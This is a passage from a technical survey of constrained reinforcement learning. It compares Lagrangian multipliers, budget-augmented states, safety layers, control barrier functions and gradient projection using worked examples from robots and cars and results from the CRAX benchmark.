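Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this problem by making the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent receives randomly chosen multipliers along with the usual state and learns the best behaviour for each combination. In the example, it learns to head for R1 when λ_1 is high and for R2 when λ_2 is high. After training ends, the multipliers continue to update while the agent is in use, based on what it has done.

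Each multiplier records how far the agent is behind on one requirement. If the agent has spent too little time in R1, λ_1 rises until the agent goes there. The agent achieves the right mixture by switching between simple policies according to the multipliers, instead of choosing randomly at each step. In the three-place example, the agent spent exactly one third of its time in R1 over the long run, although none of the individual policies achieved that share.

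They also tried a continuous version, in which an agent moved around a square with four marked regions. It had to spend at least 20% of its time in the first, 15% in the second, 10% in the third and 5% in the fourth. All 100 test runs, of 200,000 steps each, met all four requirements.

The method guarantees that, in the long run, the agent satisfies every constraint with probability 1 and its average reward per step is within η·B²/2 of the best possible. Here η is the step size, and B bounds how far any constraint signal can be from its target in one step. In the three-place example, B is 2/3 and the best possible reward is 0.33, so a step size of 0.5 guarantees a reward within 0.11 of that. A step size of 0.01 reduces the bound to 0.002, but the agent takes longer to correct a shortfall.

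Meeting the constraints only in the long run is a serious limitation for safety, since an agent with a budget for speeding could speed for an hour and then drive slowly for a day. The proof also assumes that some policy stays strictly under budget on every constraint, which is impossible when a budget is zero.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea for agents that must adapt to an unfamiliar task without further training. The agent's network predicts the immediate cost of each action, and a multiplier makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. After each episode, the multiplier rises if the cost exceeded the budget and falls if it didn't. The agent had a lower average cost than the same kind of agent without a multiplier in all five test environments, but it also had a lower final return in four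 of them.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the network predicts only the next step's cost. This correction wouldn't make a car brake for a wall several steps away, however large the multiplier.

### Calculating the weights in advance

Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, try to derive suitable weights by calculation. They consider tasks in which the system must reach a target set of states, never break a state limit, and use as little fuel, time or movement as possible. An episode ends on arrival, at the first violation or when time runs out. The reward has four parts:

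- a bonus α for reaching the target
- a guidance reward, with weight β, for getting closer to it
- a penalty λ for breaking any state limit
- a deduction for each unit of fuel or movement, with a negative weight μ

They prove that the policy with the highest total reward also solves the original problem if

λ > α, β = 0 and μ > −α/τ

where τ is the most fuel or movement that a policy satisfying all the constraints ever needs.

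A policy that reaches the target safely uses at most τ, so its deductions are less than α and its total is positive. A policy that stays safe but never arrives receives only deductions. A policy that breaks a limit receives a penalty of λ, and because λ exceeds α, its total is negative even if it arrives at the same moment. Every policy that satisfies the constraints therefore has a higher total than every policy that doesn't. Among those that satisfy them, the policy with the smallest deductions has the highest total.

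Ni and colleagues find τ by first solving two easier problems, one without the state limits and one that minimises time, and using each solution as the starting point for the next problem. This also makes up for the missing guidance reward, because the agent has already learned to reach the target.

They tested the weights on three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks without colliding, using as few moves as possible. With α = 10, they chose λ = 10.5 and μ = −0.12, then varied each by a factor of ten:

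| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| λ = 1.05 | More collisions |
| λ = 105 | Few collisions, but more moves |
| μ = −1.2 | More failures to cover the landmarks |
| μ = −0.012 | No reduction in moves |

The second and fourth settings satisfy the theorem but performed worse, so here too a penalty large enough to satisfy the theorem can be too large in practice.

The preliminary problems helped little in choosing the weights here. Three agents with 25 steps each can make at most 75 moves, so τ can't exceed 75. This bound alone shows that μ = −0.12 is safe, since −10/75 is about −0.133. In a longer task, or one where fuel use is harder to bound, a better estimate of τ would matter more.

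The theorem also doesn't require separate weights for each variable, because a single penalty covers all state limits and the episode ends as soon as the agent breaks any of them. If every limit is absolute and the agent can always respect all of them, the penalty only has to exceed a threshold. A designer who permits some violations and wants to control how many of each kind occur still has to balance the variables.

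It also returns when the system is noisy, a case the theorem excludes. Suppose one route to the landmarks is always safe, and another saves two moves but has a 1% chance of a collision. With the weights from the experiment, a collision lowers the agent's total reward by 20.5 (the lost bonus plus the penalty), so a 1% chance of one lowers the expected total by about 0.2. Saving two moves raises it by 0.24, so the agent takes the risky route. Ni and colleagues say their design is for deterministic systems and leave random disturbances to future work.

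## What other ways are there to build in a constraint, and how well do they work?

Weights and multipliers change only the reward. A designer can also change what the agent observes, how training updates the policy, or which actions reach the motors. Of these, only the last can prevent violations during training.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Sauté RL puts into practice the budget tracking that Wachi and colleagues describe. It adds a variable z to the state, which starts at the budget d and falls with every cost c:

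new z = z − c

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gives Sauté's reward as the ordinary reward while the remaining budget z is zero or more, and minus infinity once z is negative. In practice the designer picks a finite penalty, and any standard learning algorithm can then train the agent. With K constraints, the state gains K budget variables, each with its own update. The designer supplies the costs, the budgets and the penalty, but no model of how the system moves. The method doesn't protect the system during training, because the agent learns about the penalty by exceeding the budget.

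Discounting complicates the update. If a violation t steps ahead counts only γ^t as much, the remaining budget has to be rescaled at every step:

new z = (z − c)/γ

Unspent budget then grows exponentially. At γ = 0.99, it doubles about every 69 steps, so an agent that stays within its limits for a few hundred steps can afterwards violate them almost freely. At γ = 0.999, it doubles about every 690 steps.

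This would explain what Tomilin and colleagues found when they varied Sauté's budget discount on Point Goal, a navigation task with a budget of 25. With a discount of 0.95 or 0.99, the agent's cost was 100 or 94 respectively, about as high as without a constraint. At 0.999, the cost fell to 0.2, but the agent earned no reward.

### Penalising only the episodes that go over budget

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) also tracks accumulated costs in the state, but it uses a finite penalty and calculates how large the penalty must be. An episode that exceeds budget k is penalized by λ_k times its whole accumulated cost, including the part within the budget. If it stays within budget k, there is no penalty for that cost.

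Let G be the most that full compliance can cost in reward: the best return without constraints, minus the best return of a policy that never exceeds any budget. To keep the probability of exceeding budget d_k below α_k, it is enough that

λ_k ≥ G / (α_k·d_k)

The fully compliant policy incurs no penalties, so the best penalised policy must score at least as well after penalties. Its reward before penalties can be at most G higher than the compliant policy's, so its expected penalties can't exceed G. Each episode over budget k incurs a penalty of more than λ_k·d_k, which limits how often such episodes can occur.

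For the expected total cost, the condition is

λ_k > G / φ_k

where φ_k is the budget minus the highest expected cost that any policy can run up in episodes that stay within it.

For the car on a line with a budget of five speeding steps, the fastest legal trip takes 29 steps and has a return of 80, compared with 140 at full throttle, so G is 60. For a 1% chance of going over budget, the first formula gives a penalty of 60/(0.01 × 5) = 1,200 per speeding step, although anything above 5 is enough in this deterministic example. The second formula gives no finite answer, because the car can use exactly five speeding steps on every trip, which makes φ zero. Raising the budget to 5.5 permits no extra speeding step on any single trip, but φ becomes 0.5 and the bound becomes 120. Neither formula works for a budget of zero.

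Unlike the weights in the previous section, these penalties don't have to be balanced against one another, since raising any of them above its bound preserves the guarantee. But G covers all the constraints together, so adding a fourth can raise the bounds for the other three. Very large penalties also push the agent toward never exceeding any budget, which may be stricter than the designer wanted.

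A later version, *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, compares the approach with an ordinary penalty on all costs. In its example, two routes each earn a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, a third earns 3 at a cost of 3, and the budget is 4. The agent must take each route at least 10% of the time. With an ordinary penalty, the third route becomes the best choice once the penalty weight exceeds 2.5. If only the over-budget routes are penalised, the weight needs to exceed only 1, because the third route is not penalised. Both methods then earn an average reward of 4.

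Jiang and Mai's team call Sauté's hard penalty too conservative because it earns a reward of only 3. The comparison is unfair because they dropped the 10% rule for Sauté. Without that rule, the other two methods would also earn 3. None of the three finds the best feasible policy, which takes a high-cost route half the time and earns 5.5.

The extra variables also make learning harder. In a simulated highway merge with a single constraint, one of the team's two algorithms failed, and the team blames the size of the enlarged state space. Their proofs cover several constraints, but their experiments test only one at a time.

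The bounded penalty of Yu and colleagues avoids very large numbers. Their extra variable adds up past violations and subtracts credit for steps that do better than required. The agent loses reward when a positive total rises and regains the same amount when it falls. They prove that the net violation over T steps grows roughly with √T, even while the agent is learning, so the average per step shrinks toward zero. The proof covers one constraint and finitely many states. Because credit can offset violations, the guarantee limits them only over the long run, like the running multipliers in the previous section.

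### Restricting or alternating the updates

Training changes a policy in many small updates, and the designer can build the constraint into each one. CPO, the method of Achiam and colleagues, estimates how nearby policies would change the return and the cost, then moves to the one with the best estimated return among those whose estimated cost is within budget. FOCOPS belongs to the same family but still uses a multiplier, an adjustable weight on cost that starts at 0.1 and can rise to 100 in the tests by Tomilin and colleagues.

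CRPO does remove it, by alternating between two goals:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its average cost.
2. If the cost is within budget, update the policy to increase reward.
3. Otherwise, update it to reduce cost.

With several budgets, the designer also needs a rule for which cost to reduce first when the policy exceeds more than one. CRPO does little to push the policy well below a budget, because it returns to maximizing reward as soon as the estimated cost is low enough.

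The designer supplies the same costs and budgets as for a Lagrangian method, plus a maximum update size or a tolerance for switching. Both methods respond to violations that have already happened and don't check individual actions, so the agent can still do damage while it learns.

### Correcting the action

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, place a "safety layer" between the policy and the motors. It works in three steps:

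1. Before training, record how random actions change each watched variable.
2. For each variable q_i, train a small network to predict its next value as q_i + g_i·a, where a is the action and g_i depends on the state.
3. Whenever the policy proposes an action, replace it with the nearest action whose predicted values are all within their limits.

The vector g_i measures how strongly each part of the action moves the variable. If only one limit stands in the way, the third step has a simple solution:

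λ_i = max(0, (q_i + g_i·a − limit_i) / (g_i·g_i))

new a = a − λ_i·g_i

The layer applies the correction for the variable with the largest λ_i. Suppose the car on a line is moving at 0.95 with a speed limit of 1, and the policy proposes full throttle (a = 1). Acceleration changes the speed by 0.1·a per step, so g is 0.1 and the predicted speed is 1.05. Then λ = 0.05/0.01 = 5, and the corrected acceleration is 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which brings the car exactly to the speed limit.

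The formula can fail when two limits matter at once. Near the corner of a room, a robot's proposed velocity might be (1, 1) when the limits are 0.5 in the first direction and 0.8 in the second. The layer corrects only the first and outputs (0.5, 1), which breaks the second limit. Dalal and colleagues found no problems near corners in their tests. For systems where several limits matter at once, they suggest an iterative solver or a single model of the smallest margin to any limit.

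A less obvious problem arises when the variables have different units. Suppose one limit requires an acceleration of at most 0.5, another allows up to 0.8, and the policy proposes 1. If each variable changes by 1 per unit of acceleration, the values of λ are 0.5 and 0.2, and the layer applies the stricter limit. If the second variable is recorded in units ten times larger, its λ rises from 0.2 to 2. The layer then applies the second limit and outputs 0.8, which violates the first. The layer could avoid this by comparing the sizes of the corrections, λ_i times the length of g_i. The error couldn't show up in the published tests because every limit in them was a distance to a wall.

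The layer also looks only one step ahead. If the car is at x = 2.9 with a speed of 2 and there is a wall at x = 3, the correction formula gives an acceleration of −20, but the brakes can only reach −1. The car could no longer stop in time long before the layer made any correction. Dalal and colleagues deal with inertia by setting the limits a little inside the real ones. A gap of 0.05 was enough for their simulated spaceship in a corridor of width 1, but the car would need a gap of 2 at that speed, so choosing the gap still requires some knowledge of stopping distances.

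The safety layer prevented every violation during reinforcement learning on four tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship, with ten training runs each. The alternative was to penalise the agent for coming near a wall. This led to many violations at all six widths tried for the penalised strip, with no pattern to suggest a better width. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting walls and starting again.

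The safety layer protects the agent only after its networks have learned from logged data. Dalal and colleagues collected 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending an episode if the agent crossed a limit. They assume that on a real machine, a cautious backup controller would take over at that point. The variety of the data mattered more than prediction accuracy. When they held one random action fixed for a whole episode, the networks predicted better but the safety layer worked less well.

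### Training with a filter and then removing it

A barrier function can replace the learned model. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) combines the distances to all obstacles and walls into one barrier by taking their minimum. Only one inequality then has to hold at each step, and the nearest permitted action again has a simple formula.

Yang and colleagues are mainly concerned that if a filter silently fixes every mistake, the agent has no reason to stop making them. They therefore also deduct reward when a proposed action breaks the barrier inequality, with a further deduction that depends on how much the filter changed the action. They trained four versions of an agent to cross a room with obstacles and measured how often each succeeded in 1,000 test rooms.

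| Training | Success with filter in use | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and deductions | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Deductions only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The agent trained with only a filter did worse once the filter was removed than an agent with no safety training. A designer who plans to use a filter only during training therefore needs the deductions too. Nearly all of the improvement in the final policy came from the deductions. Adding the filter during training raised success without it by only 0.8 points, which is within sampling error. With random disturbances added to the motion, the gap widened to about four points (91.7% against 87.6%). The filter's clearer benefit was preventing violations during training.

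Yang and colleagues also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation, with one barrier for its distance to obstacles and another for the distance between its swinging foot and the next stair. Without a filter, the real robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, while a robot trained without the barriers caught its feet and stumbled. The designer has to supply each barrier and a simplified model of the motion it governs. Removing the filter saves computation and avoids the filter's dependence on noisy sensors, but it removes the barrier's guarantee, and a 7.3% failure rate in a simple simulated room is high if failure means hitting a person.

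### Rules about the past

Some rules concern a sequence of events, so no region of the ordinary state space can express them. For example, a motor can safely reverse direction once, but reversing repeatedly may wear out its gears.

Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, turn such rules into finite automata, machines that move between a fixed number of states as symbols arrive. At each step, the method translates the robot's behaviour into a symbol, such as "left" or "right", and uses it to advance the automaton. If the automaton enters a state that marks a violation, the agent incurs a cost. The agent also observes the automaton's current state, which indicates when one more reversal would break the rule.

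The designer supplies the rule, the translation into symbols and the cost of each automaton state. For the left-right rule, seven states are enough to record how much of either forbidden pattern has appeared. With one automaton per joint, a six-joint robot has 7^6, or about 118,000, combinations of states. The network can take each joint's automaton state as a separate input, so its input grows much more slowly than the number of combinations.

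A penalty alone does not stop the agent from breaking the rule while learning. On HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, an unconstrained agent broke the left-right rule 83 times per episode and earned a reward of 1,555. A moderate penalty reduced violations to 62 and raised the reward to 2,524, perhaps because jittery joints also make the agent run poorly. The heaviest penalty reduced violations to 17, but the reward fell to 639.

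Quint and colleagues also tried blocking. Before each action, the program advances a copy of the automaton to check whether the action would cause a violation. If it would, the program tries the agent's next choice. This works from the first step of training, provided that some permitted action always exists. That is usually true for a rule about the actions themselves, since a motor can stay still instead of reversing, but it may not be true for a rule about position, as the braking car shows. Quint and colleagues tested blocking only on Atari games, where the agent ranks a short list of actions. Continuous control has no such list, so a designer would need something like the safety layer to find a permitted action.

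Blocking during training had the same side effect as the filter in CBF-RL. In *Space Invaders*, one rule forbade moving in the same direction four times in a row. Once the blocking stopped, an agent trained with it broke this rule 14.6 times per 100 steps, compared with 10.9 for an agent trained without constraints.

In Safety Gym, Quint and colleagues gave a Lagrangian agent an automaton that tracked its distance to the nearest hazard. The agent accumulated less cost during training on 11 of 12 tasks and earned a higher return on seven. But its sensors already measured that distance, so these results are better evidence for highlighting a useful input than for adding memory.

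### The CRAX comparison

Tomilin and colleagues compared several of these methods on CRAX's eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained every agent for 500 million steps and repeated each run from ten random starting points. "Safe" again means an average cost below 25 per episode, and CRAX tests only this form of constraint, a limit on expected total cost. The comparison leaves out action filters and history rules.

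Most of the agents use PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. P3O adds a penalty weight, which in these tests grows by 10% when the policy is over budget and shrinks by 10% otherwise. The third column below applies a looser standard to the published costs.

| Method | Safe (of 24 settings) | Cost of 27 or less | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 3 (12%) | 3 | 2 |
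| PPO with costs subtracted | 12 (50%) | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 (96%) | 24 | 2 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 19 (79%) | 24 | 1 |
| Sauté | 6 (25%) | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 (71%) | 21 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 20 (83%) | 23 | 6 |
| CRPO | 14 (58%) | 21 | 3 |

Many of the "unsafe" verdicts were for costs only slightly over the budget. Seven of CRPO's ten failures had costs between 25.0 and 26.3, which is expected because CRPO switches goals right at the budget. On the easiest level of Point Goal, FOCOPS had the highest reward of any method, but its cost of 25.1 disqualified it, so PPO-Lagrangian won with a cost of 24.9. Training with a budget of 24 might have reversed many of these verdicts. When Sauté and fixed penalties failed, however, they usually exceeded the budget by a wide margin. Sauté's discounted budget may partly explain its failures, since CRAX evaluates policies on undiscounted cost.

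PPO-Lagrangian often stayed safe by giving up reward. On the middle level of Point Goal, it earned a reward of 16.7 and used 7.3 of its cost budget, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 with a cost of 24.6. But FOCOPS did badly at walking, earning less than a tenth of PPO-Lagrangian's reward at every level of the humanoid's speed-limit task. Its safe results also include many robots that barely moved. Unconstrained PPO's two wins came in settings where an agent that ignored the constraint still stayed within budget.

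The ranking also depends on settings unrelated to safety. On Point Push, where a robot pushes a block to a goal, FOCOPS did best at all three levels. But when Tomilin and colleagues reduced PPO's limit on policy changes from 0.3 to 0.1, the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and P3O on the easiest level rose from 25–34 to about 81, well above FOCOPS, while their costs stayed within one unit of the budget. A designer choosing among these methods should probably tune the underlying learning algorithm before concluding that the constraint method is at fault.

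Final scores also don't show violations during training, which Tomilin and colleagues measured for four methods on the easiest levels. P3O, which had the most wins, also exceeded the cost budget by the most on every task but one. On the humanoid's speed-limit task, P3O's average excess during training was larger than the budget itself, although its final policy was safe. The PID version exceeded the budget by less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either went over. All four methods exceeded the budget noticeably on Point Push and Point Circle, so none of them would be safe to train on a real robot without some other protection.

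### Spider Lift

Spider Lift is the CRAX task that comes closest to adding constraints one at a time. A six-legged robot has to walk forward while keeping two, three or four particular feet off the ground. Each contact by a restricted foot adds to a single cost, which has one budget. The table gives reward first and cost second.

| Method | Two feet restricted | Three feet | Four feet |
|---|---|---|---|
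| PPO, ignoring costs | 16.8 / 59.5 | 17.0 / 59.1 | 15.6 / 135.9 |
| PPO with costs subtracted | 8.6 / 23.0 | 16.3 / 56.7 | 17.5 / 115.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 15.5 / 9.6 | 4.9 / 8.8 | 0.0 / 1.4 |
| P3O | 16.6 / 12.1 | 13.6 / 14.5 | 0.1 / 1.4 |

With two feet restricted, a robot trained with P3O walks almost as well as an unconstrained one. Restricting a third foot reduces P3O's reward by about a fifth and PPO-Lagrangian's by more than two-thirds. With four feet restricted, every method that stays within budget gets essentially no reward, and P3O's score of 0.1 counts as one of its eight wins. The fixed penalty fails instead by violating the constraint. The weight that kept the robot within budget with two restricted feet let it walk almost as if it were unconstrained with three.

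The safe agents used less than a tenth of their budget at the hardest level, leaving more than 20 permitted contacts unused. The robot may be unable to walk on its two remaining feet with so few extra steps, or the agents may have stopped exploring too early. Starting with easier levels improved results on the hardest versions of two other walking tasks, which suggests that poor exploration is at least part of the explanation.

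## What goes wrong when several constraints bind at once?

Constraints can be impossible to meet together even when each is easy to meet alone. When the six-legged robot in Spider Lift stopped walking, no one could tell from its scores whether the agents had learned badly or the four restrictions on its feet left no way to walk.

### Safe apart, unsafe together

The braking car from earlier is travelling at 20 metres per second, 50 metres from a wall, and needs 40 metres to stop. It is also carrying glass, which breaks if the car slows by more than 3 metres per second each second. The car can avoid the wall or brake gently enough to protect the glass, but not both. Braking at the glass's limit, it would need 20²/(2 × 3) ≈ 67 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall at 10 metres per second.

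A controller that checks one step at a time may miss this. At 50 metres and 20 metres per second, the earlier barrier function, D − v²/10 with η = 1, requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s², which the glass can withstand. If the car is still moving at 20 metres per second at 45 metres, the barrier requires 3.75 m/s², and no action satisfies both rules. A designer who notices that the two rules interact can prevent this by using the gentler braking in the barrier from the start, which changes it to D − v²/6.

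Any union of invariant sets is invariant, but an intersection may not be. Suppose the road has a minimum speed of 10 metres per second. The states from which the car can stop before the wall form an invariant set, because braking keeps the car in it. The states at or above the minimum speed form another, because the car can hold its speed. But a car that never drops below 10 metres per second will eventually reach the wall, so every state in the intersection is irrecoverable.

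Usually, only some states in the intersection of the individual safe sets make it impossible to keep satisfying all the constraints. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) gives the example of a robot heading into a wedge between two walls. In the right-angled version, the robot moves along the diagonal of a room at 1 metre per second and is 0.25 metres from the corner. Its motors can accelerate it by up to 1 m/s² forwards or backwards and, independently, by up to 1 m/s² sideways. Braking fully while accelerating fully to the right is just enough to avoid the left wall. Avoiding the right wall requires the same braking with full acceleration to the left. The robot can't accelerate both ways at once, and braking in a straight line takes 0.5 metres, so it hits the corner.

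Merging the two barriers into one doesn't help here. Molnar and Ames propose merging partly because there may be no single action that satisfies several valid barriers at once. On the diagonal, the two walls have equal weight, so the sideways terms cancel, and the merged inequality requires braking at 2 m/s² when the motors can deliver only 1 m/s². The designer still has to check that the merged function is a valid barrier.

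Breeden and Panagou instead design each barrier as if the motors were weaker than they are. If each wall's barrier assumes only half the available acceleration in each direction, the two corrections add up to full braking with no sideways push, which the motors can deliver. The robot must then be at least 0.5 metres from the corner at this speed, which is exactly its stopping distance. Near a single wall, however, the robot has to keep twice the necessary distance. In sharper corners the two corrections partly oppose each other, and Breeden and Panagou use an iterative search to remove the remaining infeasible states.

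### When a filter has no valid action

A safety filter fails if no action satisfies every barrier inequality. In *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026), a drone may be able to accelerate away from each obstacle, but not from all of them at once. A small linear program can check whether a valid acceleration exists before the filter runs. If none exists, the drone uses a fallback action that the safety guarantee doesn't cover. The paper also doesn't prove that a drone with a valid action now will have one at the next step. It suggests reacting to obstacles earlier, flying more slowly or using stronger motors.

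Such conflicts can be common when robots share a space. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, divide the responsibility for each shared constraint so that the robot with the least room to spare has as much room as possible. In 320 paired simulations, this cut the share of control steps with no valid action from roughly 50% to 6.2%. Safety violations still occurred in 24 of 160 runs (15%), down from 118 of 160. The method can also identify the cause of a conflict. In 94% of 52 infeasible cases, it found an interaction between robots that restored feasibility when relaxed.

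Finding conflicts before the robot moves is safer. *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022) gives an algorithm for this that the designer runs once, offline. Several requirements and actuator limits together may leave a safety filter with a valid action in only part of the state space. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) certifies a region where the filter always has a valid action.

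### More constraints than actions

Each barrier inequality can be written as c_i + d_i·a ≥ 0, where a is the action and c_i and d_i depend on the state. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) uses an exact test of whether one action can satisfy all the inequalities. They are compatible if and only if Σ λ_i·c_i ≥ 0 for every set of nonnegative weights λ_i that cancels out the action, so that Σ λ_i·d_i = 0.

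For the car with the glass, at 20 metres per second and 45 metres from the wall, the inequalities are −3.75 − a ≥ 0 and 3 + a ≥ 0. Adding them gives −0.75 ≥ 0, which is false, so no value of a satisfies both.

The test also shows why the number of actions matters. If the vectors d_i are linearly independent, the action cancels only when every weight is zero, so the constraints are always compatible. A robot with m independent actions can have at most m linearly independent vectors, so conflict becomes possible when there are more than m constraints. For upper and lower limits on the same variable, the action does cancel, but a positive remainder proportional to the gap between the limits is left. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that m actions can keep m variables within their intervals, 2m limits in all, provided the actions can move each variable independently.

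However, their result assumes that actuators can apply unlimited force. The robot in the corner had two constraints and two independent actions, but its motors were too weak to satisfy both constraints. A robot can also sometimes satisfy more constraints than it has actions, since a push to the left moves it away from any number of walls on its right.

*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the counting rule as a working assumption. The paper extends ATACOM, a safety layer that converts the agent's action into one that moves along the constraint boundaries instead of across them. The layer must be able to cancel any drift toward a boundary. According to the paper, in many practical cases this means the robot must have at least as many independent actions as active constraints, which are constraints with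 no margin left.

The original layer has another problem when several constraints are close. It suppresses motion away from a boundary as well as toward it, so an agent that gets near one has trouble leaving. The new version, ATACOM-DC, works in four steps:

1. Compensate for the system's drift.
2. Take the action that the agent proposes.
3. Calculate whether that action would bring each constraint closer to violation, and switch off the constraints that it would not.
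4. Adjust the action using only the remaining constraints.

Magliano and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone and on two air-hockey robots (a three-joint planar arm and a full industrial arm), with 15 training runs per method. The industrial arm had limits on its joints, its workspace and the height of some of its links. ATACOM-DC learned faster than ATACOM in all tasks and generally performed better at the end. Violations were close to zero for both and usually similar or lower for ATACOM-DC, except early in training. On the industrial arm, faster motion may have caused small violations because the layer's model left out the motor torques and the low-level controller.

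These experiments show that a less restrictive filter can speed up learning. They don't test what happens when the counting assumption fails, which is the case most relevant to a designer with many constraints.

Constraints with budgets also need a joint solution. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard *Slater condition*, which assumes that a single policy stays strictly below every budget. To guarantee no violations during training, they also assume that the agent knows such a policy and its costs. For a car, this policy could be a cautious rule-based driver. A designer who can supply such a policy has already shown that the budgets are compatible.

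### Conflicting gradients

Even when a feasible policy exists, it may be hard to find through training. Suppose a highway has a minimum speed of 10 metres per second and a maximum of 20, and an untrained car sometimes drives at 5 and sometimes at 25. Driving at 15 would satisfy both limits, but an update that slows the car everywhere reduces its violations of the maximum and worsens its violations of the minimum.

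Let g₁ and g₂ be the directions in which small changes to the policy's parameters reduce two costs fastest. They *conflict* when their inner product is negative, because a small step along either one then increases the other cost. For example, in a policy with two parameters, g₁ = (3, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1) conflict because their inner product is −3.

*Projection* removes from each direction the part that opposes the other:

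g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / g₂·g₂)·g₂ = (3, 0) + 1.5 × (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5)

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₁·g₂ / g₁·g₁)·g₁ = (−1, 1) + ⅓ × (3, 0) = (0, 1)

The inner product of a step with g₁ or g₂ gives the rate at which the step reduces that cost.

| Step | Reduction in cost 1 | Reduction in cost 2 |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ + g₂ = (2, 1) | 6 | −1 |
| g₁′ + g₂′ = (1.5, 2.5) | 4.5 | 1 |

The plain sum makes cost 2 worse because g₁ is larger. The projected sum reduces both.

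Some step always helps two directions at once unless they are exactly opposite, but with three directions there may be no step that helps them all. In a plane, three directions of equal length at 120 degrees to one another add up to zero, so a step that helps two of them must harm the third. This is less likely to be a problem with a neural network's many parameters than with a robot's few action dimensions. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, project in action space while the agent is collecting data, but with only two directions, one for reward and one for cost.

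#### Dropping the constraints that clash

*Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covers conflict among the safety constraints themselves, as well as *redundant* constraints, whose gradients point in nearly the same direction. A speed limit and a ban on leaving the road are often redundant, since a fast car tends to violate both. Adding their gradients counts much of the same problem twice and makes the agent overcautious.

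The GradS method shuffles the constraints at each update, so that each one gets used over time, and keeps the first. It then goes through the others in order, keeping each one only if its gradient is neither too similar nor too opposed to those already kept. Finally, it picks one of the kept gradients at random and scales it by the share of constraints kept.

Yao and colleagues compared GradS with three other rules, testing each with four Lagrangian algorithms. In one task, a simulated car had to circle quickly without crossing a boundary, driving too fast or driving too slowly. The table shows averages over the four algorithms, with five training runs each. The cost shown is the most violated constraint's cost divided by its budget, so a value of 1 or less means all three budgets are met.

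| Constraint gradients used at each update | Reward | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|
| GradS | 197 | 0.72 |
| All of them | 22 | 2.94 |
| One chosen at random | 213 | 1.44 |
| The most violated one | 5 | 2.73 |

The car failed on both reward and safety when each update used all the gradients, so it wasn't giving up reward for safety. Yao and colleagues think conflicting constraints trapped it near its initial behaviour. The last two rows support this, since both rules use one gradient per update and only the random choice let the car learn its task.

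GradS was less successful when a car had to reach goals under the same three kinds of constraint. It met the budgets on average but earned a reward of only 2.2, compared with 9.8 for the random choice, which used almost twice its budget. The convergence proof also has an error term that grows with the number of gradients dropped, so the method may settle near a solution without reaching it.

#### Reward against risk

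*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) applies projection to a different conflict, between the reward and a single measure of risk. The method, CCPO, combines all violations into a number between 0 and 1 and learns to predict how this risk develops under the current policy. If the directions for more reward and less risk conflict, CCPO projects both as above and adds them, with weights that stop the larger gradient from dominating. If they are almost exactly opposite, it only reduces risk. With exact gradients and small enough steps, every projected update provably increases reward and reduces risk.

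In tests, CCPO had to brake a car for an obstacle from 15 combinations of starting distance and speed. It avoided the obstacle every time, and its average cost, which covers speed, braking effort and changes in acceleration, was 1.05% above the best possible. CPO was also safe, but its average cost was 39% above the best possible. Three other methods each hit the obstacle from at least one starting state.

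CCPO had the lowest violation rate on three of four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks and nearly the lowest on the fourth. On Car Goal, its violation rate was 0.48% and its return was 28.6. The method with the highest return on that task, 30.7, had a violation rate of 6.6%. PCRPO, an earlier method that also projects gradients, had a violation rate of 12% and a return of 24.9. Projection alone therefore can't explain CCPO's results, and CCPO's risk measure probably matters at least as much.

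That measure also limits how CCPO can handle conflicts between constraints. Like a pooled budget, it combines the constraints before training compares update directions, so an update can reduce the total risk while making one of the violations worse.

### Combining barriers with "or"

All the conflicts so far come from AND rules, where every condition must hold. A controller can impose an AND rule by listing one inequality per barrier. An OR rule requires only one condition to hold, so the controller has to choose which one to enforce. If it always enforces the condition with the largest margin, its output may jump when another condition's margin becomes the largest.

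The separate conditions that Ong and colleagues place on each margin avoid this jump, because they are looser for the margins that matter less. If at least r conditions must hold and h is the rth largest margin, each margin h_k must satisfy

dh_k/dt ≥ −η·(h + |h_k − h|)

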